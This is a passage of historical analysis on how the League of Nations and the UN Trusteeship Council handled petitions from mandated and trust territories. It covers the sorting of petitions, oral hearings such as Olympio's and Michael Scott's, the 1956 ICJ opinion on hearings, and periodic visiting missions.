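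The two members examined each original communication and provisionally classified it. If an unusually large number of petitions raised general problems in one territory, they produced a single summary, with a heading for each subject and the petitioners' names. If many petitions described the same incident, they compiled the relevant passages in the petitioners' own words. The trustee received this compilation together with three full typed copies of every petition.

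A petition could fit either class if, for example, it asked for independence and mentioned as evidence that the police had beaten the petitioner's brother. The committee then checked whether an earlier petition about the same incident had already gone through the full procedure. If so, it added a footnote citing that petition and could leave the new one among the general petitions.

Between 23 July 1957 and August 1959 the committee classified 13,639 communications. It put 11,784 of them, or 86 per cent, in the general class and 1,148 in the specific class. It classed 691 as other communications about the Council's work and 16 as inconsequential. The Standing Committee reviewed these decisions and changed three.

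Part of the shift towards general petitions probably came from campaigns by political organisations in the Cameroons, since a campaign produces many letters with the same demand. On 12 July 1957 the UN Trusteeship Council (1957) dealt with a group of such petitions in one resolution. The petitioners it named included individuals, local party committees in the Cameroons and in Paris, and Cameroonian students in Toulouse. On the same day the Council adopted a separate resolution, *Petition from Bernard Kamto* (UN Trusteeship Council, 1957), on one man's complaint.

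The new committee's first task helps show how much the sorting mattered. The Council told it to review 1,131 petitions that the Secretariat had already circulated but that had not yet been examined, 1,068 of them about French Cameroons. The committee left only 173 in the full procedure. It moved 333 to the general class and 78 to the class of other communications, and found 547 inadmissible under the rule about courts. The Council approved all these decisions.

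So the petitions of nearly half the people in this queue went unexamined because they concerned matters the courts had decided or could decide. The rule was as old as the Council, and the Standing Committee might have rejected the same petitions later. But it was a harsh rule to apply in bulk to a territory where the trustee was in conflict with a political movement, because the petitioners had to rely on the trustee's own courts. In the Bahai case of 1928, the Mandates Commission had examined the merits of a court's judgment, though only with the trustee's support.

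### What the trustee could still hold up

The trustees could no longer stop petitions from reaching the UN. The packages from French Cameroons are good evidence of this, since some contained letters from organisations that France had dissolved. But the Council still had to consult the trustee, and in practice it often could not finish examining a petition without the trustee's help.

This became obvious at the session of January and February 1960, which had 393 specific petitions on its agenda. The Standing Committee reported on three of them, and 95 lapsed because French Cameroons had just become independent. The Committee did not examine the remaining 295, because no special representatives of the trustees from the territories concerned were present. Of the unexamined petitions, 127 came from Somaliland, 124 from British Cameroons, 22 from French Togoland and 22 from five other territories.

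The rules did not clearly require the committee to wait. They entitled the trustee to have a special representative at the examination but did not make one compulsory. However, they required the committee to complete its work without a representative only where the trustee had agreed, which suggests that consent mattered. The Soviet delegate argued that the committee should have examined the 295 petitions anyway and that, as a standing body, it should have met between sessions as often as it needed to. The 1956 UN Trusteeship Council rules support him on the second point, since they required the committee to meet "as often as necessary".

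For most of the 295 petitioners the result was probably a delay of a few months. At the next session, from April to June 1960, the committee reported on 359 of the 388 petitions on the agenda and on 111 late additions. The United Nations record does not trace each petition, but its figures for each territory suggest that the committee reported on most of the 295 at this session. Because French Togoland became independent on 27 April, the Council dropped the territory's open petitions, including 22 of the 295. The committee also left five petitions from other territories unexamined because the trustees had not sent their observations.

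A more serious dispute had taken place the year before. In the summer of 1959, the Standing Committee reported that it had considered 740 petitions from the two Cameroons. The UN Trusteeship Council's *Official Records* for 5 August 1959 show that the Soviet delegate, Antonov, refused to accept this, pointing out that the committee had written three reports on 88 petitions from Somaliland but only one on all 740 from the Cameroons. The delegate of the United Arab Republic, Mufti, deplored that the committee had worked without a special representative for either territory.

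According to the United Nations record, the French delegate gave a different account, saying that his government had looked into the complaints and made a special representative available. The committee's chairman, Caston, said that the committee had followed the rules strictly. He was the British delegate, and Britain ran one of the two territories in question. The official count of petitions that received the full procedure in that session is 841, which must include most of the disputed ones to be that high. If Antonov was right, the Council had answered hundreds of petitions that nobody had properly examined.

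In 1958 and 1959 the committee also set aside dozens of petitions without examining them because Britain or France would not comment on letters from parties they had banned. A trustee could therefore still prevent an examination, but other governments could now see it doing so. India said in the August debate that 59 such petitions had been set aside because of the trustee's attitude, but it could not get them examined.

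### Replies that referred petitioners to the trustee

Petitioners who completed the whole procedure often received very little. The Standing Committee's usual draft resolution first drew the petitioner's attention to the observations of the trustee and its special representative, then made recommendations "wherever necessary". A man who had complained about a district officer could wait a year or more for a resolution that referred him to the government's answer.

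In 1961 the Soviet delegate told the Council that the examination of petitions had become "a mere formality", because the action taken was often only a standard form of words. The Soviet Union had its own reasons for attacking colonial governments, but it also sat on the Standing Committee, and five years earlier the United Nations record had described the same wording as the committee's normal practice.

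The pace of the work also supports the criticism. At its meeting of 5 August 1959, the Council adopted all 34 draft resolutions before it on petitions from Somaliland, most of them by twelve votes to none with two abstentions. It then decided that it needed no special information about what Italy had done in response to 31 of them, possibly because those resolutions had not asked Italy to do anything. The committee did, however, hold back eight other Somaliland petitions until Italy could supply more information, which Italy expected to have before the end of the year.

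Such a reply still had some use, because it gave petitioners the trustee's written explanation and the record of what the delegates had said about it. A petitioner who thought the explanation was false could write again and say why. But the rules did not provide for petitioners to answer the trustee's observations before the committee drafted its resolution, so the trustee usually had the last word on questions of fact. The League's procedure had the same gap.

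By 1956 many of the Secretariat's replies to dissolved organisations in French Cameroons were coming back marked as undeliverable. The French delegate suggested writing instead to the individuals who had signed the petitions, India agreed, and the Secretary-General adopted the idea.

### Was the sorting unavoidable?

Some sorting was clearly necessary. In 1956 the Council examined 588 petitions under the full procedure, more than in any earlier year with separate figures on record. At that rate, it would have needed 56 years to examine the 33,000 communications from French Cameroons. Without sorting, the 506 personal complaints would have stayed in the packages with the other communications.

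There is also a good argument for treating general petitions differently. If ten thousand people ask for independence, ten thousand separate resolutions will not help them. The annual debate on the territory was where the Council could act on the request, and delegates could take the number of letters into account there.

The Trusteeship Council also placed some checks on the sorting. The two-member Committee on Classification could include both a trustee and a non-trustee, as it did in 1960 with Australia and the United Arab Republic. Council members could read any original petition. They could also ask for a petition that the committee had merged with others to be reproduced separately, if the Standing Committee or the Council agreed. An early proposal to the Council would have let any single member ask for a petition that the sorting had set aside to go on the agenda.

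These checks led to only three corrections in 13,639 decisions, which could mean that the two members sorted extremely well or that nobody had time to check their work. A petitioner whose grievance appeared in a summary under a heading like "political situation" had no right to appeal the classification.

The volume of mail explains only part of what went wrong. The Standing Committee could have met between sessions to reduce the backlog, but according to the Soviet delegate it did not. The Council also treated anonymous petitions as general and put off 295 cases because the trustees' representatives were absent, neither of which the volume of mail required.

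The backlog disappeared when the territories became independent. The Council abolished the Committee on Classification in 1961. India wanted to close the Standing Committee as well because it expected fewer petitions. Australia thought this too optimistic and argued that a preliminary examination was still useful. The Standing Committee was abolished in 1962, when three territories were left and only ten petitions had come in. From then on the Council examined every petition itself. In its four sessions from 1963 to 1966 it had twenty to consider, ten of them specific. It took various decisions on them but adopted no resolutions.

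## Oral hearings: whether petitioners could speak in person

The written procedures of the League and the UN gave petitioners no set opportunity to answer the trustee's comments. At an oral hearing, a petitioner could respond to those comments and take questions. The League never officially held an oral hearing. The UN held them from 1947, but no petitioner had a right to one.

### How the question reached the League Council

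The UN Secretariat's history of the League debate, printed in the International Court of Justice's *Request for Advisory Opinion*, begins in July 1923. The Anti-Slavery and Aborigines Protection Society had written to the Mandates Commission about the Bondelzwarts, a people in South West Africa whose rebellion South Africa had crushed the year before. The members disagreed about whether to hear someone "prepared to put forward the native case", and telegraphed the society that they would welcome written information.

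In October 1925 the chairman decided to tell petitioners that the Commission did not consider it a duty to receive them, though he would always be happy to hear what they had to say. At the same session, a member suggested that a representative of the Palestinian Arabs could give evidence, and the chairman reminded him of this decision.

The next request came in early 1926, while France was fighting a revolt in Syria. A Syrian delegation went to the Commission's session in Rome and asked for a commission of inquiry, or at least an interview. The Commission refused both. William Ormsby-Gore, a former member who was by then a junior minister at the Colonial Office, told the House of Commons that one or two members had then seen the Syrians privately. He said the Commission felt after this that it had to put the matter on a regular footing (Hansard, the record of British parliamentary debates,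 1926).

In June 1926 the Permanent Mandates Commission asked the Council for its views on hearing petitioners in person, before making a definite recommendation. The League of Nations study of 1945 records that the Commission reported it had sometimes been "unable to form a definite opinion" on whether a petition was well founded. It thought a hearing "might appear indispensable" in those cases.

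The foreign ministers of the two largest trustees, Austen Chamberlain of Britain and Aristide Briand of France, reacted angrily. At the Council in September, they accused the Commission of exceeding its powers and behaving as if it governed the territories itself, the Jewish Telegraphic Agency reported. They also attacked a long new questionnaire that the Commission wanted trustees to follow in their annual reports. *Mandate Problems*, a cable from Geneva in the New Zealand newspaper archive Papers Past, reports that Chamberlain opposed both plans in one speech. The Commission's Dutch vice-chairman, Van Rees, replied that such criticism could make its work impossible.

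Ormsby-Gore later pointed out that the Commission had only asked for a ruling, and the wording of its report supports him. Delegates to the League Assembly also sided with the Commission that month, and their rapporteur said that nobody should restrict its existing competence, according to the Jewish Telegraphic Agency. But this was little help to petitioners, because the Commission had never exercised a power to hear them.

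The Council asked the trustees for their opinions, and all of them opposed hearings. On 7 March 1927 the Council resolved, without discussion, that there was "no occasion to modify the procedure". The Dutch rapporteur's report said that the Council might still decide on an exceptional procedure if the usual sources could not supply the necessary information in a particular case. Since the Council's decisions required unanimity and the principal trustees sat on it, any of them could have blocked such a procedure.

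### The trustees' four objections

The League of Nations study summarises the trustees' replies. Hilton Young, a British member of parliament, gave the fullest public defence of their position in the Commons debate of 14 December 1926.

The trustees argued that a hearing would turn the Commission into a court. If it heard a petitioner, it would also have to hear the trustee's representative, and the two would argue their cases in front of it. Young compared this to a prosecution in which the subject accused the governor and the governor might be found guilty. He thought the Commission should be an "invigilator", a watchman who reported to the Council.

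But the Commission already did much of what Young feared. It compared accusations with answers and published its conclusions. In 1928 it would find that the Bahais of Baghdad had suffered a denial of justice, and it would condemn Olaf Nelson's motives while he was in Geneva asking to be heard. Hearing petitioners would have made the procedure look more like a trial, mainly because the missing party would have been present, but it would not have made the findings any more binding. Young also accepted that a watchman needed "all the means of knowledge", which is hard to reconcile with a ban on questioning petitioners.

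The trustees also worried about their authority. Young said that a government must have a single visible ruler, especially among "Oriental or African peoples". He thought they would regard whoever heard complaints against their governor as sovereign, but offered no evidence for this. The next speaker accused him of knocking down "a bogey which he himself has set up", because nobody had suggested giving the Commission executive power.

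A hearing could still have weakened a trustee politically. An official who had told villagers that nobody outside would listen to them would have been in a difficult position if their spokesman came home from a hearing in Geneva. But written petitions carried some of the same risk, and the League had accepted it when it allowed them. The UN's later experience also counts against Young's prediction that hearings would "swiftly and inevitably" destroy the trustee's authority. Britain governed Tanganyika until 1961, years after people from the territory began speaking at the UN.

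The third objection was that hearings would attract people who wanted to cause disorder rather than correct abuses. Young imagined a hostile government sending agents and money into a mandate to organise petitions. That could happen with written petitions too, and the Commission would have had a better chance of discovering that a foreign power had paid for a petition by questioning the petitioner than by reading the text. Publicity is a stronger reason for concern, since an agitator might want a platform in Geneva more than a favourable decision. The Commission could have limited this risk by holding hearings in private and choosing whom to hear.

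Finally, the trustees observed that in countries with rules on petitions, petitioners were not usually entitled to a hearing. The comparison was weak because citizens of Britain or France whose petitions failed could vote against the government or ask a member of parliament to take up the matter, while the inhabitants of a mandate had no vote over the trustee. A national government could also send someone to investigate a petition, whereas the Commission did not make inquiries in the territories. And the Commission had asked only about hearings in cases that it could not otherwise decide, not about a hearing for every petitioner.

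None of the four objections included a solution for cases in which the Commission could not tell whether a complaint was true. It still had to answer the petitioner, and it could rely only on the documents and the trustee's representative.

### Private interviews

The Commission soon applied the Council's decision more strictly than the rapporteur had worded it. In 1927 the Rehoboth Community of South West Africa asked for a hearing on its written petition. The Commission asked the Council to tell the petitioners that it could "in no circumstances" grant them a personal audience. In 1933 the Indian Association of Dar es Salaam wanted a representative present when the Commission discussed its petition about the postal service with Britain. William Rappard, the Swiss rapporteur, replied that the Commission had "neither the desire nor the right" to depart from its rules and traditions.

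Individual members could still meet petitioners in private. They discussed the practice in June 1928, and the chairman said he trusted his colleagues' tact and saw no need for a rule. A petitioner who travelled to Geneva therefore depended on each member's willingness to meet, and Nelson, who arrived that month, did not get his hearing.

Private interviews with individual Commission members avoided the appearance of a trial but were less fair than an official hearing. The trustee's representative was not there to correct false statements, and the petitioner could not know how the member would describe the conversation to the others. In 1926 *The Times*'s correspondent had suggested a more orderly version, with one member interviewing the petitioner on the Commission's behalf. A speaker in the Commons said that Sir Frederick (later Lord) Lugard had endorsed the idea. It would have given the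 Commission a spoken account without bringing the two sides into the same room.

### The UN's two routes to a hearing

The United Nations abandoned the League's ban on oral hearings. Under rule 80 of its rules of procedure, the Trusteeship Council could hear a petitioner speak in support of a written petition, but only on the subject of that petition. In exceptional cases it could hear a petition that nobody had submitted in writing, provided that the Council and the state administering the territory knew the subject beforehand. The Council voted on requests for hearings.

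Petitioners could also ask to speak before the General Assembly's Fourth Committee, where the trustees were a small minority. A petitioner whom the Council refused might still be heard there, and a petitioner might also speak before both bodies. The Meru of Tanganyika used both in 1952 to protest their eviction from their land. Julius Nyerere, the future president of Tanzania, addressed the Council in 1955.

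### The Ewe hearing of 1947

The first petitioner to speak before the Trusteeship Council was Sylvanus Olympio, a businessman from French Togoland, in December 1947. He represented the All-Ewe Conference, an organisation of the Ewe people, who had been divided after the First World War between British Togoland, French Togoland and the British colony of the Gold Coast. The frontiers separated farmers from their land and traders from their markets, and children on either side learned a different European language at school. Olympio asked for the whole Ewe country to come under a single administration.

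In a joint reply, Britain and France agreed that the frontier caused hardship but refused to unite the Ewe. They argued that drawing new borders around one people would break up the existing territories and set a bad example for the rest of Africa. Instead they offered to ease customs and travel restrictions and to set up a standing consultative commission, where representatives of the inhabitants would discuss common problems with officials.

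The Council welcomed these measures as a first step, asked the two governments to keep consulting the Ewe, and told its first visiting mission to West Africa to pay special attention to the problem. The consultative commission began work in 1948. The Council and the Assembly then considered the question for years, and a visiting mission wrote a special report on it in 1955.

But the Ewe did not get a single administration. In 1956 a majority in British Togoland voted to join the Gold Coast, which became independent as Ghana the next year. French Togoland became independent under Olympio in 1960, and the frontier between the two territories is now an international border. The hearing made the Ewe demand prominent more quickly than a letter probably would have, but it did not change the position that Britain and France had brought to the meeting.

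### Which requests the Trusteeship Council granted

In 1955 and 1956 the Council received 14 requests for hearings and granted 6, according to the United Nations record of practice. From 1957 to August 1959 it granted 11 of 15, according to the next United Nations record, though one of the 11 applicants did not appear. In total, the Council granted 17 of 29 requests across both periods.

The table lists the twelve refusals. The votes for refusal come first.

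| Date | Who asked or what about | Vote | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 1955 | Three petitioners from French Cameroons | Not given | They could speak to the next visiting mission |
| Early 1955 | An organisation in British Togoland that wanted a lawyer living elsewhere to speak for it | 7 to 4, 1 abstention | It would set a precedent that was hard to control |
| Mid-1955 | A petitioner from French Cameroons who wanted an earlier refusal reconsidered | 6 to 6 | Tied vote |
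| Early 1956 | Three political organisations in French Cameroons | 7 to 5, 2 abstentions | France had dissolved them |
| November 1958 | Three requests about French Cameroons | 7 to 5, 2 abstentions (one request); 7 to 6, 1 abstention (two requests) | The Fourth Committee had already heard the petitioners |
| Mid-1959 | One request about French Cameroons | 7 to 2, 3 abstentions | The subject was not on the agenda |

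Eleven of the twelve refusals concerned French Cameroons, the territory where the trustee's account was most in dispute. The reasons varied, and some were sensible when considered individually. For example, a person whom the Fourth Committee had just heard at length did not urgently need a second hearing. Several of the votes were very close. In two of those held in November 1958, one member changing sides would have reversed the result.

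The Council did grant some hearings on French Cameroons. It heard petitioners from the territory in the summer of 1956, one session after examining the territory's annual reports, and adopted a resolution with recommendations to France. It granted further requests for hearings on the territory in 1957 and 1958.

In 1955 and 1956 the Council granted six requests for hearings, all from residents of the territories and all on general questions it was already discussing. It heard five of the six while examining the territory's annual report. This was a good time to influence the debate, and the trustee's special representative was there to respond. But it meant that petitioners used hearings mainly to argue about a territory's politics. In those two years, the Council did not grant a hearing to anyone who complained only about his own dismissal or land.

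Members continued to disagree about the purpose of rule 80. In 1958 the Australian delegate wanted the Council to weigh the substance of each petition, the attitude of the trustee and the petitioner's connection with the territory. India and the Soviet Union replied that the rule did not distinguish between inhabitants and outsiders. That summer the Council considered two requests for hearings about the Pacific islands. The United States, the islands' trustee, asked that the speakers keep to the welfare of the inhabitants and avoid matters before other UN bodies. The Council granted both requests for hearings.

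### Michael Scott and South West Africa

These rules did not cover South West Africa, which South Africa had refused to place under trusteeship. On 26 November 1949 the Fourth Committee nevertheless heard Michael Scott, an Anglican clergyman who spoke for the Herero and other peoples of the territory. Scott had visited Herero leaders and brought their petitions to the UN. He told the delegates about the land the Herero had lost and their opposition to becoming part of South Africa. Ten days later the Assembly asked the International Court of Justice for an advisory opinion on the territory's status, which the court gave in 1950.

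Scott spoke for people who could not come. In 1951 the Fourth Committee invited Herero leaders, including Chief Hosea Kutako, to speak at its session in Paris, but South Africa did not let them travel. Just as a trustee had been able to delay a letter under the League, one that controlled passports could still stop a witness from attending, whatever the supervisor's rules on hearings.

The Assembly set up a Committee on South West Africa in 1953 and told it to examine petitions in detail and to follow the League's procedure "as far as possible". South Africa refused to forward petitions or comment on them. To get around the refusal to forward them, the committee asked inhabitants to resubmit their petitions through South Africa, as the League would have done, and treated a petition as validly received if it had not arrived that way after two months.

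The Committee on South West Africa was unsure whether it could grant hearings. Its rules referred any request to the Assembly, and the first one came in 1955. In the Fourth Committee, the United States, Mexico, Pakistan, Syria and Thailand proposed declaring hearings inadmissible because the League had not held them, while leaving members free to meet petitioners privately, but they later withdrew the proposal. On 3 December 1955 the Assembly voted by 32 to 5, with 19 abstentions, to ask the International Court of Justice whether the Committee on South West Africa could hear petitioners. On the same day it sent that committee a statement by Michael Scott, whom the Assembly's own Fourth Committee had heard again that autumn.

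### Could the UN use a power the League had never used?

In its 1950 opinion, the International Court of Justice held that the UN's supervision of South West Africa should not exceed "that which applied under the Mandates System" and should follow the League Council's procedure as far as possible. The General Assembly later asked only whether it would be consistent with that opinion for the Committee on South West Africa to hear petitioners. In *Admissibility of Hearings by the Committee on South West Africa* (1956), the Court answered yes by eight votes to five.

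They first widened the question, taking it to be whether the Assembly could authorise the committee to hold hearings. They also limited it to people who had already sent a written petition. The majority's argument then ran as follows:

1. The main purpose of the 1950 opinion was to keep supervision of the territory effective.
2. The League Council had created the right of petition itself in 1923. It could therefore also have authorised hearings, "had it seen fit to do so".
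3. The Assembly had taken over the Council's role and had the same authority. The mandates system had not frozen in the form it had reached when the League ended in 1946.
4. A hearing would not add to South Africa's obligations. It would help the committee test petitions that South Africa refused to comment on, and South Africa itself had an interest in that.
5. The words "as far as possible" allowed changes that practical considerations made necessary, and South Africa's refusal to cooperate was one.

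The Court attached a condition: the Assembly had to be satisfied that hearings were necessary for effective supervision.

The second step is crucial because it separates what the League did from what it had the power to do. The five dissenting judges rejected this step. They read "applied" as referring to actual practice, not to supervision that "might have been applied". They argued that if the Assembly held every power the Council had held, including the power to change its procedure, telling it to follow the old procedure as far as possible would have been pointless. They also refused to take South Africa's conduct into account, since the Assembly had asked only about the meaning of an opinion written before most of that conduct. They accepted that the Assembly might have grounds to depart from the 1950 opinion, but said that this would involve political considerations outside the Court's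 domain.

Their reading of the disputed sentence is the more natural one. Sir Hersch Lauterpacht, who voted with the majority, largely agreed with it. In his separate opinion he saw "a distinct element of unreality" in relying on a power that the League Council could have used only by unanimous vote, when its members included trustees who opposed its use. He also thought that hearings plainly increased supervision. He was not persuaded that they benefited the trustee by exposing fraud, because that argument assumed that most petitions were fraudulent.

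Lauterpacht reached the same result by different reasoning. He compared supervision as a whole before and after South Africa stopped cooperating. The committee had lost South Africa's annual reports and its comments on petitions, and hearings would make up for only part of that loss, so overall supervision would still not exceed what had existed under the League. He added that a government which had repudiated an arrangement could not insist on a literal reading of the parts that protected it. If South Africa resumed its reports and forwarded petitions, the committee would have to stop holding hearings.

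This is a better argument than the majority's, since it does not depend on what a reluctant League Council might have done. But its result is limited, because it would not have helped petitioners against a trustee that reported on time and disputed every complaint. Two other judges in the majority also had reservations about the majority's reasoning. Judge Winiarski would have allowed hearings only because of the exceptional situation, while Judge Kojevnikov regarded even purely oral petitions as a right of the inhabitants. So only five of the thirteen judges accepted the majority's reasoning without a separate statement.

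The opinion was advisory and gave no individual petitioner a right to speak. In January 1957 the Assembly authorised the committee to hold hearings.

### What a hearing adds to a written petition

The most useful thing a hearing adds to a written petition is the chance to ask questions. A delegate who reads that police burned a village cannot tell from the letter whether its author was there. In a hearing, the delegate can ask for a date, an officer's name or the source of the story. Lauterpacht conceded that hearings might attract "fanatics and seekers for self-advertisement", but he thought false statements were harder to correct in a written petition, especially when the trustee was absent.

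A hearing can also help petitioners answer the trustee, which usually had the last word. A petitioner who has read the trustee's observations can dispute them in person while the supervisor is still considering the matter. The hearing doesn't provide this opportunity if the petitioner speaks and leaves before the trustee responds, because the petitioner has then only presented the petition aloud.

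Oral hearings have some benefits that have little to do with evidence. By travelling to New York, Olympio drew the attention of delegates and journalists to a people most of them had probably never heard of, and he could talk to delegations outside the meeting. But hearings can distort the result, since a fluent speaker with a weak case may make a better impression than a nervous one with a strong case. They also favour organisations that can pay for the journey. A farmer with a complaint about a district officer could more easily afford to post a written petition.

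Petitioners who appeared in person also gave up the protection of anonymity. The UN accepted anonymous letters, but a speaker had to give a name, face the trustee's representative and, in most cases, return home to the territory the trustee governed.

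## Visiting missions: seeing the territory and meeting its people

Oral hearings favoured people who could travel to New York. On a visiting mission, UN representatives travelled to the territory. They could look at a school or hospital themselves instead of reading about it in the trustee's annual report, and they could ask other people in the district about a petitioner's complaint.

The UN relied on periodic visits to inspect the trust territories. These took place at regular intervals and covered a territory's administration in general, whether or not anyone had complained. The UN rarely carried out special investigations of particular events or complaints, and it did not station inspectors in the territories, where they could have watched officials at work all year. The League's Mandates Commission never officially visited a mandate.

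### The League's debate on visiting Palestine

Proposals for inspection date from the start of the mandates system. At the first League Assembly, in 1920, the delegate of Haiti suggested that each trustee send a yearly "mission of control" to its mandates. The mission's members, drawn as far as possible from the trustee's own parliament, would question the inhabitants about the administration, and their report would go to the League Council. The League of Nations study of 1945 also mentions a bolder plan, which it attributes to the historian Arnold Toynbee, for an international inspectorate with very wide powers that would answer only to the Mandates Commission. The League adopted neither plan, though the second was the closest anyone came to proposing resident inspectors.

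The Mandates Commission took up the question in October 1925, when it examined a petition from the Executive Committee of the Palestine Arab Congress, which had suggested a visit. The Spanish rapporteur, Leopoldo Palacios, thought Britain's explanations had not given the Commission enough information, and he proposed that it consider going to Palestine at a time agreed with the Council.

The Italian chairman, Marquis Theodoli, favoured visits, which he thought would benefit both the trustee and the population. He believed the Commission could ask the Council to send investigators to any mandate when the ordinary sources of information fell short, and he saw no objection in principle to including members of the Commission. The Portuguese member argued on legal grounds that the Council could certainly send investigators to a mandate, since it had just sent commissioners to two independent countries,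 Greece and Bulgaria, to look into a dispute between them.

William Rappard, the Swiss member, had already been to Palestine and told his colleagues the trip had "entirely changed his point of view". He hoped other members would go too, but he opposed an official proposal from the whole Commission because he expected it to cause "an explosion of feeling".

The Dutch vice-chairman, Van Rees, agreed that the lack of a right to investigate was a weakness of the mandates system, but he mostly opposed visits. He argued that an inquiry into one issue would end up covering the trustee's whole policy, which would damage the prestige of the local government, especially in a disturbed country. He also doubted that visits would achieve much in practice.

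Lord Lugard, the British member, called the proposal "quite impracticable". He said no trustee could accept it, because the visitors would form a court of inquiry with the trustee as defendant. He allowed that an inquiry might be desirable to settle a specific point, such as a disputed frontier or a punitive action, but said the Council should appoint the investigators and the Commission should only advise that an inquiry was needed. He added that few members could manage the journey.

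Van Rees's fear that an inquiry would spread to the whole of a trustee's policy was odd, because the Council had decided in 1920 that supervision covered the whole administration of a mandate. An inquiry that broad would only have examined on the spot what the Commission already examined on paper. Lugard made a better, practical objection, which was that the Commission consisted of part-time experts who came to Geneva for a few weeks at a time, while a serious tour of a distant territory could take months. But that was a reason to send other people, as Theodoli had already suggested.

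The Commission postponed its decision and told the Council that it doubted it could make an adequate recommendation on such a complex subject from written documents alone, even with the help of the trustee's representative. Östen Undén, the Council's Swedish rapporteur, replied in December in the League of Nations' *Permanent Mandates Commission* (1925). He acknowledged that the Commission worked "under certain limitations" and assured it that the Council would ask only for its best judgment on the information it had. In 1926 the Commission examined the petition without having seen Palestine.

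Hansard (1926) records that on 29 March 1926 a Major Crawfurd asked in the House of Commons whether Britain would welcome members of the Commission who wanted to see the British mandates. Leo Amery, the Colonial Secretary, said that Britain had nothing to conceal, but pointed out that the inhabitants would regard even an individual member as an official visitor. He declined to give an opinion until the League Council had considered the matter, and he expected the Commission to raise it there. The Commission, however, had put the question off, and its British member had insisted that no trustee would agree.

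In 1926 the Commission wrote that if supervision were its only task, it would naturally propose a visit or a local inquiry in every difficult case. It did not do so because it also had a duty to help the trustees.

### The commissions that the League did send

The League Council never ruled on whether the Mandates Commission could visit a mandate, but it sent other people to several. In 1924 it appointed a commission to collect facts about the frontier between Iraq and Turkey. In 1931 it appointed another to study the frontier between Iraq and Syria, and the next year arranged for a third to mark that frontier on the ground. In 1930 it created a commission to settle the rights of Jews and Muslims at the Wailing Wall in Jerusalem. It sent three observers to the Sanjak of Alexandretta, a disputed district of Syria, at the end of 1936, and in 1937 set up a commission to organise elections there.

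These decisions undermine the claim that local inquiries were impossible, since the Council had the authority to hold them and found people to carry them out. In most of these cases, however, governments had brought a dispute to the Council and wanted an answer. The Wailing Wall commission did deal with the claims of inhabitants, but it had to decide between two religious communities rather than judge a complaint against Britain.

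The Council hardly ever involved the Mandates Commission in these inquiries. It made an exception in October 1932, when it asked whether the proposed frontier between Syria and Iraq was in the interests of the two territories. The Mandates Commission replied that it had only the commission of inquiry's report, and that nothing in the report justified saying the frontier was against their interests. The Italian representative thought this cautious answer entirely legitimate, and told the Council that in similar cases it should enable the Mandates Commission to give a definite opinion.

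### How the UN organised a periodic visit

Article 87 of the UN Charter settled the question that the League had avoided, by providing for periodic visits. The United Nations records of practice for the 1950s and 1960s show how the Trusteeship Council normally arranged them:

1. It chose a region. The eleven trust territories lay in East Africa, West Africa and the Pacific, so a yearly mission to one region could reach every territory once in three years. Neither the Charter nor the Council's rules required this interval.
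2. It agreed the dates with the trustees.
3. It asked four of its member states to nominate one person each. Two of the four ran trust territories and two did not. The nominees were usually diplomats who already sat on the Council, and during the mission they answered to the Council alone.
4. It gave the mission its instructions. The members had to report on progress towards self-government and the other aims of trusteeship, and follow up matters raised in annual reports, petitions and earlier missions. They also had to accept petitions and investigate those that seemed to deserve it, in consultation with the trustee's local representative.
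5. The mission toured the territories with a staff from the UN Secretariat. Local officials helped it along the way.
6. It adopted a report on each territory. The trustee and the members of the Council received the report immediately, and the public could read it two to four weeks later.
7. The Council discussed the report together with the trustee's annual report and its written observations on what the mission had found. It then passed a resolution inviting the trustee to consider the mission's conclusions carefully, and had the report and the observations printed together.

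A mission normally included no nationals of the trustee it was inspecting. But a British diplomat, Sir Hugh Foot, chaired the 1962 mission to Nauru and New Guinea, even though Australia ran Nauru partly on Britain's behalf.

The trustee had other ways to influence a visit. It knew the dates in advance and could prepare. Its officials helped the mission travel, so they could learn whom the members had met. The mission also had to consult these officials when it looked into a petition. An inhabitant with a complaint against the district officer might find that officer standing beside the visitors. Private interviews reduced this problem but could not remove it, because people in a small place notice who goes to see the mission.

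The length of the visits varied a good deal, as the United Nations records show:

| Year | Territory | Days in the territory |
|---|---|---|
| 1955 | French Cameroons | 32 |
| 1955 | British Cameroons | 17 |
| 1956 | New Guinea | 35 |
| 1956 | Western Samoa | 13 |
| 1957 | Tanganyika | 40 |
| 1957 | Ruanda-Urundi | 22 |
| 1957 | Somaliland | 20 |
| 1960 | Tanganyika | 22 |
| 1960 | Ruanda-Urundi | 30 |
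| 1961 | Pacific islands | 31 |
| 1962 | Nauru | 4 |

The longest of these stays was forty days in Tanganyika, which had about eight million people, or 200,000 for each day of the visit. Four days in Nauru allowed much closer attention, because the island had only a few thousand inhabitants. With one visit every three years, Tanganyika was also without UN observers for more than 96 per cent of the time. A mission could form a view of the schools or the legislature during its stay, but it had little chance of catching an official who took bribes, or of returning a few months later to see whether a petitioner had suffered for talking to it.

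In 1960 the Council accepted that its visits to the Pacific had been too hurried. It decided to split the region between two missions because the American-run islands were too scattered for one team to study properly along with the rest of the region. It also allowed the 1967 mission to those islands to bring experts on agriculture and economic development, who could advise the members but had no independent status.

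### Special investigations and the French objection

Rule 97 of the Trusteeship Council's rules of procedure also let the Council begin a special investigation whenever it thought conditions in a territory made one desirable, but only "in agreement with the Administering Authority". The Council had sent no mission under this rule by August 1959, and it sent none in the next seven years.

In early 1955 France disputed the Council's power to send special missions. The General Assembly had asked the Council to send one to British and French Togoland to study whether the two should unite and what should happen to the British part. El Salvador, India and Syria proposed one mission with two separate sets of duties, the special study and the regular three-yearly inspection. The French delegate refused, arguing that Article 87 allowed the Council to send only periodic missions. But a periodic mission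 was due in French Togoland that year, and France would accept the special study if it formed part of that mission's normal work.

The sponsors rewrote their proposal to meet France's objection about the mission's legal character, and the Council adopted it by eleven votes to none, with one abstention. The mission still carried out the study and wrote a separate report on it, but France lost very little in practice.

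France's reading of the Charter was also doubtful. The last paragraph of Article 87 allows the UN to take "other actions" that conform to the trusteeship agreements, and rule 97 would have been pointless if the Council could never investigate outside the regular cycle. A better argument for France was that rule 97 required its consent.

In 1957, at France's own request, the Assembly sent a commission to French Togoland to examine how a new constitution was working. The Assembly later elected a commissioner to supervise the elections of April 1958. New Zealand also asked for a separate mission to Western Samoa in 1959, to help prepare for the end of trusteeship there. Both trustees wanted the UN's approval for changes they were already making, whereas a trustee with something to hide had no reason to invite a mission.

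After violent disturbances broke out in Ruanda-Urundi in 1959, the Council avoided the problem by instructing its regular 1960 mission to East Africa to make a special investigation of their causes. This worked only because a visit was already due. If the disturbances had begun just after a mission left, the Council might have had to wait almost three years for the next one or ask Belgium to agree to an extra visit.

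### Western Samoa, 1947: a petition that brought a mission

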